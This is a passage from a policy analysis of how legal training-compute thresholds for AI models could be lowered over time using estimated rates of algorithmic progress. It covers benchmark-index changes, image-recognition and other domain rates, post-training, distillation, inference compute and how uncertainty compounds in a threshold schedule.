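Scher and the commenter each predicted the least training compute that any model scoring 65 on the index would have used by September 29, 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 a year earlier with 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 x 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 x 10^22 to 1.9 x 10^24 | 20x |
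| The commenter | 3 x 10^23 FLOP | 6 x 10^22 to 10^24 | 13x |

The two forecasts are close despite the argument that preceded them. Progress of only 3x a year would have left the requirement at about 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP, which is outside the commenter's interval but inside Scher's.

The date has passed, and neither forecaster appears to have published a result. Changes to the index now make it difficult to produce one. Version 4.0 replaced three of the ten benchmarks, and VentureBeat reported that the best scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and changed the weights. After a smaller update in August raised scores slightly, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5 as the leader with 63, so no model had reached 65 on that version.

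In September, Artificial Analysis also dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because the best models had saturated it, and replaced another test in version 4.3. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on that version. The index has since reached version 5.0.1, with nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Two ways of settling the forecasts remain. Someone could run the ten benchmarks of 2025 on recent small models whose training compute is known, which would answer the original question. Or they could look for models that match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current index with less training compute. This is easier, but the index now includes office tasks, so a newer model could match the score because its developer trained it for those tasks, without being any better at the old questions.

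### Benchmarks and loss as yardsticks for a law

What happened to the forecasts could also happen to a statute that named an index and a score. Within ten months, a model could have dropped below the score set in law with no change in its abilities. Loss on a fixed text doesn't have this problem, though it is a poor guide to rare and dangerous skills.

Benchmarks can measure something much closer to the danger a legislator has in mind. Cybench, one of the 38 benchmarks on the combined scale, tests skill in breaking into computer systems, and a law about cyberattacks could rely on tests of that kind alone. A general index may not track such a skill closely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software repair than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a test of locating photographs. But a narrower set of tests has fewer scores,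 and the annual rate is already uncertain with all 38.

The combined scale also handles saturation better than an average of current tests, because new benchmarks can be added while old scores still count. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its *AI software progress* page reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166. The scale still depends somewhat on which benchmarks it includes. When the team dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly growth in frontier capability varied from 0.43 to 0.64 units. A government using such a scale could freeze the set of tests for each review period, then score the same models on the old and new sets before switching, as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods in a price index.

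Gaming is harder to deal with, because the best protection against it reduces transparency. Artificial Analysis has given more weight to private test questions so that developers can't train on them. But a company challenging a legal threshold in court couldn't examine those questions either, unless the law gave it a confidential way to do so. Also, if an agency recalculated the rate from public data, every unusually efficient model would lower the threshold for all developers, including the one that built it. Companies just below the threshold would then have a further reason to keep their training compute secret, and missing compute figures are already the biggest gap in the data behind these estimates.

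## Rates from image recognition and other domains

Secret compute figures are less of a problem in image recognition, where researchers can retrain public models and count the operations themselves. Hernandez and Brown did this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months. A later study of the same task estimated a halving time of nine months. Neither figure comes from the kind of model that current laws cover, so a legislator needs a reason to think that either applies to those models.

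### Retraining models to match AlexNet

The target was 79.1% *top-5 accuracy*, meaning the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of AlexNet and its successors, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted the operations each one needed to reach the target. The figures for the most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0, came from its developers.

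The compute for a training run is the number of passes through the training images, times the number of images, times the operations needed to make a prediction for one image, times three. The factor of three covers both making the prediction and adjusting the model, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction.

AlexNet: 90 x 1.28 million x 0.77 billion x 3 = 2.7 x 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 4 x 1.28 million x 0.39 billion x 3 = 6.0 x 10^15 FLOP

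The first total is 44 times the second, which is 5.46 halvings. Over 84 months, that gives a halving time of 15.4 months, or an annual factor of 1.7x, close to the published 16 months. One table in the paper gives the period as six years, which would shorten the halving time to 13 months. Another labels the totals as teraflop/s-days, a unit about 86 times too large for the table's inputs, but this doesn't affect the ratio.

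Some choices of method affected the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30x. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the size of training adjustments, which often raised the measured efficiency of later models two- to fourfold. Over seven years, such errors have a limited effect on the halving time. A gain of 30x gives a halving time of 17 months, and even a gain of 11x, a quarter of the published figure, gives 24 months.

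Hernandez and Brown think 44x is probably too low because developers tuned only AlexNet for this level of accuracy and designed the later models to go well beyond it.

### Nine months from the same task

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the published results of about a hundred image classifiers. Their equation, leaving out random error, is:

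accuracy = σ(C) x σ(D)

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the combined benchmark scale. Accuracy here counts only the model's first guess. C rises with the date and with actual compute:

C = α_1 + α_year x (Year - 2012) + α_compute x ln(compute)

D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. The halving time in years is ln 2 x α_compute/α_year. The central estimates are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which gives 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Averaging over many resampled data sets gives the published figure of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. This is equivalent to 2.5x per year, with a range from 1.4x to 10x.

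The data were barely enough to fit an equation with this many unknowns. Erdil and Besiroglu built in a preference for small slopes because, without it, about 5% of the resampled data sets gave unrealistic values. They also had too few models from the early years to test whether the rate of progress changed, so they assumed it was constant, and they warn against concluding that it really was.

They offer two reasons why their rate is faster than the earlier one. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so better algorithms seem to save more when the target is hard. However, the paper's appendix suggests that this explains little of the gap between the two rates.

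| Accuracy held fixed (first guess only) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

AlexNet scored about 63% on this measure. At that level, the appendix gives a halving time of under eight months, half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. The tenfold variation between accuracy levels, which critics of fixed targets often cite, comes almost entirely from the last row. The accuracy level in that row is slightly above the roughly 87% that the best recent models reached without extra training images.

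The second reason is that published results benefit from faster software libraries, while retraining every model with modern software hides that benefit. This benefit matters little for a compute threshold, because a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time.

The choice of models probably accounts for more of the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained models and any designed through automated search. That rule would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44x series. Hernandez and Brown gave AlexNet better starting values than it had in 2012, which made the old model look more efficient. Neither paper separates these effects. The two results don't strictly conflict, since 16 months lies inside the later study's interval, as Epoch AI points out in its summary.

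### Translation, games and classical algorithms

Hernandez and Brown found faster progress outside image recognition. A translation model from 2014 took 4.0 x 10^19 FLOP to train. Three years later, a transformer matched its performance about 20% of the way through a run of 3.3 x 10^18 FLOP. It therefore needed 61 times less compute, which corresponds to a halving time of six months. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system with a fifth of the compute after two months, a halving time of 25 days. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall roughly 25,000-fold in a year. Hernandez and Brown caution that one team refining its own system differs from a whole field making progress.

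Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, studied programs that learn by trial and error in games and simulated robots. He used published training curves to find how many *samples*, or steps of experience, each method needed to reach a given score. The number halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. Ho and colleagues summarise these results as 5 to 18 months, which is narrower than Dorner's full range of 4 to 24 months.

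Compute can rise even when the number of samples falls. If a new method needs half as many samples but processes each one four times as often, its compute doubles. Dorner mentions larger networks and repeated use of the same samples as possible sources of progress, and both use more compute. Progress was also uneven, with almost none on Atari in 2016. In 2019, two of the best results with very few samples came largely from retuning a 2017 method, after researchers had taken a new interest in learning from little experience.

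Rates vary even more among classical algorithms, the exact procedures that computers use for problems such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 algorithm families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers. Around half had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The median family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items and by 28% on problems with a billion, so the gains depended on scale here too. Improvements tended to come in rare, large jumps.

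Sherry and Thompson describe a mistake that a legislator could easily repeat, generalizing from one kind of problem. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from better algorithms had far exceeded gains from faster chips in many areas, but its evidence came from linear programming alone. Research on AI efficiency has a similar bias, because researchers measure tasks on which the field has visibly progressed. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that all of their tasks had attracted heavy investment and shown clear progress.

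| Domain and study | Quantity that falls | Halving time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Hernandez and Brown | Training compute | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Images, Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute | 9 months | 2.5x |
| Translation, Hernandez and Brown | Training compute | 6 months | 4x |
| Atari games, Dorner | Samples | 10 to 18 months | 1.6x to 2.3x |
| Robots using images, Dorner | Samples | 4 to 9 months | 2.5x to 8x |
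| Median classical family, billion items, Sherry and Thompson | Operations to solve a problem | 34 months | 1.3x |

### Agreement between the vision and language estimates

Ho and colleagues note that their eight-month estimate for language falls within the ranges for image recognition, reinforcement learning and some classical algorithms. Its closeness to the nine-month estimate for images is not independent confirmation of a general rate, because Erdil and Besiroglu developed the method used for images and co-wrote the language study, which adapted it. Both fits divide the effect of time by the effect of scale, so Whitfill's objection that better laboratories may also choose systematically larger or smaller training runs applies to both. A flaw in the shared method could push both estimates the same way.

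The agreement was also easy to achieve because the interval for images is wide, running from about 4 to 25 months. A language estimate of 5 or 20 months would also have fallen within it.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The vision figure comes from the compute term alone and leaves out gains in data efficiency, which the study estimates separately and cannot distinguish from zero. The language figure includes such gains, and in the central estimates they account for nearly all of it. The totals agree, but the two fits attribute them to different sources, so they give little support to a common rate.

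Comparing methods within one field is more informative. For images, retraining gave 1.7x a year and the statistical fit gave 2.5x. For language, small-scale experiments mostly gave 2x or less, while the fit gave about 3x. The choice of method therefore seems to matter about as much as the difference between images and text. The fits may exaggerate progress, or the experiments may miss gains that appear only at larger scales and harder targets.

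### Domains that a threshold covers

Image classifiers differ in both kind and scale from the general-purpose models that current laws cover. By the count above, 10^25 FLOP is nearly 40 million times the compute used to train AlexNet.

Rates from one domain may still apply to others to some extent. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains in image recognition mainly to techniques that are not specific to images, such as normalization. They expect similar rates for other tasks with heavy investment and visible progress, but think the same techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks. OpenAI, where both worked, also said it was unclear whether the trend extends to other AI tasks.

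According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the revoked US order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of genes and proteins. Developers of models above it had to report on their security, testing and other risk management. If a new law revived that threshold and lowered it by formula, with a halving time of eight months, it would fall to 4.4 x 10^21 after three years. With a halving time of 16 months, it would fall to 2.1 x 10^22, almost five times higher.

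Epoch AI separates protein language models, which generate sequences, from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict a protein's structure or other properties. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the specialised models. A single threshold that halved every eight months would therefore reach them more than two years before it reached the specialised models.

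Most of the available trends measure something other than algorithmic progress. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, describe rapid scaling of biological models from 2017 to 2021, then a marked slowdown. Growth in scale does not show how much less compute a newer model needs for the same result. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that even basic measurements of what these models can do, and how fast that is changing, are missing. Without an agreed test of capability, researchers cannot hold capability fixed and measure how long the compute needed to reach it takes to halve.

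### Options when a domain has no measured rate

A law could set a separate rate for biological models once someone has measured it. An agency could choose a test closely related to the dangerous capability, retrain public biological models from different years until they reach the same score, and count the operations each one needed, as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers. This would cost money and take time, but it would not depend on companies disclosing their compute.

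Until then, the law could leave the level fixed. This would avoid bringing developers under the law because of an untested assumption, but the threshold would miss more models as methods improved. If the true halving time were eight months, a fixed level would be about 23 times too high after three years. A fixed threshold for biological models can also become looser than a falling general one. A general threshold that started at 10^26 and fell 3x a year would drop below a fixed biological threshold of 10^23 after a little over six years.

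The third option is to borrow a rate and say so. Lu (2026) does this in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, using the 16-month figure to illustrate AI scaling in general while stating that AI has no single accepted rate. A statute could likewise name the source of its borrowed rate, explain why the rate is expected to transfer, and have it expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

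Borrowing a rate from another domain is easier to defend for a duty to report, where covering too many developers puts only a small burden on each. For expensive testing or a ban on training, a fixed level with a deadline for measuring the real rate is safer. In either case, the starting level may matter more than the rate. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) suggested 10^26 operations for models trained on very large biological data sets, a thousand times the level in the order, with a lower level for especially sensitive data.

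## Post-training, distillation and inference compute

Even an estimate from the right domain can miss progress that happens after the main training run. The eight-month halving time excludes post-training by design, yet much of a finished model's skill now comes from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software tools and extra time to reason. These methods let a model reach a given capability with a smaller main training run. They also use some compute, which the law may count.

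### Gains from single techniques

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted published results for post-training techniques into compute-equivalent gains. They ran no experiments, so they usually compared a model that used the technique with a larger one that other researchers had already tested without it. For example, Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was at least 20x. Toolformer's tools also included a translation system, but it showed no significant improvement in translation.

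Where no suitable larger model existed, the team assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. One technique trains a second model, called a verifier, on human judgements of each step in a solution instead of only the final answer. It raised a mathematics score by 8 percentage points. In the same experiments, about 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points, so the technique's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

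| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of the main run | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9x on many tests | none | 10x |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | over 26x in mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training the verifier on each step | about 8x in mathematics | 0.001% | unchanged |
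| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI summarises the usual gain in this study as 5x to 30x per technique. The individual figures are rough. For one mathematics test, the straight-line method gave a combined 1.2-million-fold gain, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. A very high figure can mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. Developers also tend to publish the tests where their technique does best. The step-by-step figure comes from comparing two sizes of Google's PaLM, and the larger one had too little training data for its size. When the team repeated the comparison with newer models, the gains were smaller.

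The techniques are also cheap enough for people other than the original developer to apply. A model that lacks a dangerous capability at release may gain it later without another large training run. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. A legislator could similarly start the threshold below the compute that the capability requires today.

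### From a list of gains to a yearly rate

Converting a 10x gain to an annual rate requires choosing a period to spread it over, and that choice is largely arbitrary. The gain is 10x a year if spread over one year, 3.2x a year over two, and 1.6x a year over five. Davidson and colleagues think some techniques, such as submitting the most common of many answers, may be one-time gains because researchers may not find a much better way to choose an answer. Others, such as tool use, have more room to improve.

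Suppose that in one year pre-training became 3x more efficient and developers also adopted a technique worth 10x, so the compute needed for the capability fell 30-fold. If the law then used 30x a year as its anchor rate, the threshold would fall 27,000-fold in three years. If the technique was a one-time gain and pre-training kept improving at 3x a year, the compute needed would fall 270-fold over three years, including the first. The law should therefore count the 10x once, in the threshold's starting level.

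The gains also don't necessarily multiply. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, combined six techniques that raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of them slightly lowered the score when added. Together, the six were worth about 6x, whereas multiplying six gains of 5x, the low end of the usual range, would have given more than 15,000x.

Gains from combining techniques also vary by task. When Google fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers, the estimated gain was 5x on grade-school mathematics and 67x on university course problems. Adding a majority vote among many answers raised these gains to 6x and 2,400x respectively. The team suspects that returns diminish as techniques accumulate, but says it lacks the data to test this.

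### Reasoning models

The largest recent change in post-training is the *reasoning model*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x on some benchmarks.

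They first fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model on which o1 was probably based. The result was about 9x on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second was the first with reasoning training added. Those gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

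The gain comes partly from new training and partly from the models writing more before they answer. Ho and Berg separated the two by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and found a roughly even split. Since the two factors multiply, an even split of a 10x gain is about 3.2x from each. Extended thinking increased the model's output 10- to 20-fold, so the gain from writing more requires considerably more inference compute.

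The estimate could be too low, because newer GPT models also had better pre-training, which makes the fitted curve steeper than compute alone would. It could also be wrong about which model preceded which. About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and creative writing and identifying where photographs were taken barely benefited. Mathematics and programming benefited most, perhaps because a computer can check the answers during training. Software can also often test whether a hacking attack works, so a law aimed at hacking may need to allow for a larger drop in required compute than one aimed at laboratory skills.

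After the initial jump, developers can keep improving reasoning models by using more compute for reasoning training. These gains come from growth in compute, so they should not count as algorithmic progress. An Epoch AI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* found that growth in reasoning-training compute must eventually slow.

### An informal 3x a year

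A yearly rate for post-training would be more useful to a legislator than any of these one-off gains. The main estimate Ho knows of is 3x a year, which he cites in his newsletter for Epoch AI. It comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic called the estimate informal and did not explain how it was derived. Ho doubts that anyone should take it seriously, and the fact that it matches the 3x estimate for pre-training is not evidence for either figure.

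Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment once a model had gained fourfold in effective compute on relevant tests, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. The policy does not claim that the two conditions are equivalent. If they were, they would imply progress of 16x a year.

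The policy has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, uses a 3x improvement in algorithmic efficiency to illustrate what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean. If compute and efficiency each grew 3x in a normal year, effective compute would grow 9x, and a year at double the pace would bring 81x. The 3x figure is hypothetical and covers algorithmic efficiency in general, so a statute could not cite it as a measured rate for post-training.

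### Missing figures for post-training compute

Researchers cannot easily replace the informal figure with a measured one, because developers rarely publish how much compute they spend after the main training run. In February 2026, Ho's newsletter still listed the rate of progress in post-training as an open problem. Estimates based on benchmark scores capture some of the gain from post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training.

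This omission hardly mattered for older models. Scher, whose study for MIRI produced the 16x and 60x rates, believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in his data. He names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

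If post-training makes up a growing share of training compute, leaving it out makes progress look too fast. Suppose a capability requires a main run of 10^25 FLOP and a negligible amount of post-training. A year later, a developer reaches the same capability with a main run of 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP and another 3.3 x 10^24 of post-training. The main run is 3x smaller, but total training compute has fallen only 1.5x, to 6.6 x 10^24 FLOP. A researcher who knew only the size of the main runs would report progress of 3x per year and could not detect the error.

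### Counting the teacher in distillation

Distillation creates a larger accounting problem. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 10^25 FLOP, then uses its outputs and 10^23 FLOP to train a student that matches it on the relevant tests. Whether this counts as a hundredfold saving depends on how much of the teacher's compute the student's total includes. The table assumes that generating the teacher's outputs took 10^22 FLOP.

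| Compute counted for the student | Total | Apparent saving over the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 10^23 FLOP | 100x |
| Its own training and the generation of its data | 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP | 91x |
| Those two and a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP | 9x |
| Those two and all of the teacher's training | 1.01 x 10^25 FLOP | none |

Dividing the teacher's compute by ten would make sense if ten students learned from it, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the AI Act's Recital 111 does, adds little in this example. Nearly all the difference comes from the teacher's training, so a statute should specify whether to count that training.

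Distillation has reduced training compute in practice. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used about a tenth of the compute. Orca's own training took about 8 x 10^22 FLOP. Including GPT-4's training compute, which outsiders estimate at 2 x 10^25 FLOP, would make Orca's total roughly 240 times larger.

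*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled because it studies how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. This is sensible for measuring frontier progress, because distillation adds little to it. The exclusion is incomplete, since developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher.

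Scher keeps distilled models in his estimate for MIRI. He argues that developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones, so estimates of catch-up progress should include that benefit. He accepts that access can be restricted, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

For a law about a fixed capability, Scher has the better argument. Once the teacher exists, the next developer needs only 10^23 FLOP, and a student with a dangerous capability is just as dangerous however much compute its teacher required. But a rate based on distilled models depends on access to teachers, so it could be too fast if strong models became harder to query or a treaty stopped developers from training new ones. In the main calculation of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, including known distilled models changed the rate only from 6x to 5x, so the choice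 may matter less across many models than it does in the example. That comparison cannot account for undisclosed distillation, however.

### Inference compute in place of training compute

*Inference compute* is the compute a model uses when it answers. A developer can often use more of it and less training compute, for example by letting a smaller model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. In the AlphaCode results, a version with about 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in inference replaced at least a hundredfold increase in training.

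Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that this leaves a gap in the AI Act and in the revoked US order, whose thresholds create no duties for inference. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. He does not derive these numbers, and the AlphaCode result covers only programming problems that software can check.

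Using more inference compute in place of training compute also inflates a rate of progress based on benchmarks. Suppose an old model trained with 10^25 FLOP reaches a certain score with short answers, and a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches it by writing 20 times as much. The measured progress is 10x. With short answers, the new model might need 3.2 x 10^24 FLOP of training to reach the same score. Progress in training would then be only about 3.2x, and the remaining 3.2x would come from longer answers. Developers can repeat the gain from longer answers only by making answers longer still.

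For the MIRI estimate, Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting. He defends this choice by arguing that someone misusing a model mainly cares whether it can do a task at all, because inference is usually cheap. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter who disputed his rates replied that models are still far from carrying out catastrophic tasks, and that running costs do matter for the most demanding work they can do today.

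The agency should choose a spending limit per task that suits the danger in question, and test old and new models under the same limit. A single successful design for a weapon could justify thousands of dollars of inference, while a fraud scheme that needs millions of messages could not justify that much per message. The agency should also run older models in ways that benefit from the extra spending, for instance by generating many answers and submitting the most common one. If it tested models only with short answers, it would overestimate the training compute needed for the task, and the law would miss smaller models that can do the task when they reason for longer.

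### The matching rule

The anchor rate and the legal definition of training compute must count the same things. Otherwise the formula lowers a threshold on one quantity at the rate at which another falls. In the earlier example, the main run shrinks 3x a year while total training compute falls 1.5x. If both trends continue for two years from 10^25 FLOP, the main run falls to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and total training compute to about 4.4 × 10^24, so using the wrong rate would put the threshold off by a factor of four.

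| Compute that the law counts | Anchor rate | Threshold after two years | Compute needed, on the law's count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run and post-training | 3x, from main runs only | 1.1 x 10^24 | 4.4 x 10^24 | four times too low |
| Main run only | 1.5x, from total training compute | 4.4 x 10^24 | 1.1 x 10^24 | four times too high |
| Main run only | 3x, from main runs only | 1.1 x 10^24 | 1.1 x 10^24 | none |
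| Main run and post-training | 1.5x, from total training compute | 4.4 x 10^24 | 4.4 x 10^24 | none |

California's law counts post-training compute, but most published rates of algorithmic progress use compute figures for the main training run. The state therefore risks the error in the first row, and its law would gradually cover models that lack the capability it targets. The error in the second row would let models with that capability escape the law.

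An estimate that leaves out the gains from post-training, as the loss-based rate does, can lower the threshold too slowly even if it counts the same compute as the threshold. Suppose pre-training improves 3x a year and post-training adds another 3x, as in Anthropic's informal estimate, and that the two multiply, which nobody has shown. The compute needed to reach a given capability in a finished model would then fall 9x a year. A threshold lowered 3x a year would be nine times too high after two years, even if post-training used almost no compute.

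The rule also applies to distillation. If a law adds the teacher's training compute to the student's, it would already cover the student in the example above, at 1.01 x 10^25 FLOP. The anchor rate should then come from data that count teachers in the same way, or from models trained without teachers. If the law leaves out the teacher's compute, the rate should include distilled students at their own, much lower compute. For inference, the starting level and the rate should both come from tests with the same spending limit, which the agency should publish next to the rate.

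A legislator should therefore settle the definition before choosing an estimate. The law could also require developers to report compute for the main run, post-training and synthetic data separately, so an agency could recalculate the rate under any of these definitions. The agency would still have to trust the developers' numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute.

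## How uncertainty and delay change a legal schedule

A rate can produce a poor schedule even if it covers the same compute as the law. Every published rate is uncertain and describes past progress. The schedule formula applies the rate every year, so it repeats any error in the rate. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP, the level in California's law, and applies six published rates. The thresholds come from putting each rate into the formula and do not appear in the studies.

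| Rate | Source of the rate | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x a year | Gundlach, GPT-2 speedrun | 6.3 x 10^25 | 2.4 x 10^25 | 9.5 x 10^24 |
| 2.1x a year | Gundlach and colleagues, small-scale experiments | 4.8 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2.4 x 10^24 |
| Halving every 8.4 months | Ho and colleagues, language-model loss | 3.7 x 10^25 | 5.1 x 10^24 | 7.1 x 10^23 |
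| 6x a year | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 x 10^25 | 4.6 x 10^23 | 1.3 x 10^22 |
| 16x a year | Scher for MIRI, median | 6.3 x 10^24 | 2.4 x 10^22 | 9.5 x 10^19 |
| 60x a year | Scher for MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^20 | 1.3 x 10^17 |

The choice between the two slowest rates matters little, since their thresholds are only a little over 2x apart after three years. The slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 38, and their thresholds by about 53,000 after three years. If the threshold fell by 1.6x a year, a developer with a cluster that performs 10^18 operations a second could train for about nine months before reaching the three-year threshold. If it halved every 8.4 months, the developer could train for two months, and if it fell by 60x a year, for less than eight minutes.

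### Carrying an interval through time

Using a single study's rate in a formula also magnifies the uncertainty in that rate. The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

| Time since the start | Halving every 14.3 months | Halving every 8.4 months | Halving every 4.5 months | Gap between the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
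| One year | 5.6 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^25 | 1.6 x 10^25 | 3.5x |
| Three years | 1.7 x 10^25 | 5.1 x 10^24 | 3.9 x 10^23 | 45x |
| Five years | 5.5 x 10^24 | 7.1 x 10^23 | 9.7 x 10^21 | 560x |

The gap widens this fast because the formula multiplies. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and each schedule is a straight line:

log10 threshold(t) = log10 starting threshold - r x t

A threshold that halves every 4.5 months falls by 0.80 factors of ten each year, and one that halves every 14.3 months falls by 0.25. On a log scale, the two therefore move apart by 0.55 each year. They differ by a factor of 45 (10^1.65) after three years and about 560 (10^2.75) after five. A constant error in the rate produces an error in the threshold that grows in proportion to time on this scale.

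An error in the starting level, by contrast, stays proportionally the same. A threshold that starts twice as high as it should be is still twice as high five years later if the rate is right. Year-to-year variation around a known average rate causes an error that grows, but more slowly than the error from a wrong rate. Fast and slow years partly cancel, and if they are independent of one another, the typical error on the logarithmic scale grows with the square root of time. After four years it is twice as large as after one, while the error from a constantly wrong rate is four times as large. A legislator can therefore tolerate uneven progress more easily than a wrong estimate of the average rate.

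The interval is also lopsided. After three years, the threshold at the slow end is 3.4 times the central one, while the threshold at the fast end is one-thirteenth of it. The central schedule will therefore be wrong by much more if the true rate lies towards the fast end than if it lies towards the slow end.

If a drafter averages the two ends of this interval to get one number, the result depends on the unit. In months, the ends are 4.5 and 14.3, and their average is 9.4. In halvings per year, the ends are 2.67 and 0.84, and their average of 1.75 is a halving time of 6.8 months. In annual factors, the ends are 6.3x and 1.8x, and their average of 4.1x is a halving time of 5.9 months. With these three halving times, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would fall after three years to 7.0 x 10^24, 2.6 x 10^24 and 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP, respectively.

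Averaging the halvings per year has the advantage of keeping the threshold halfway between the two ends on the logarithmic scale at every date. But a drafter seldom needs to average the ends, because the study publishes a median of 8.4 months, and a median doesn't depend on the unit. If half of the fitted halving times are shorter than 8.4 months, half of the annual factors are higher than 2.7x. An average does depend on the unit, so a statute that averages several figures should name the unit it uses.

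### Uncertainty within a study and disagreement between studies

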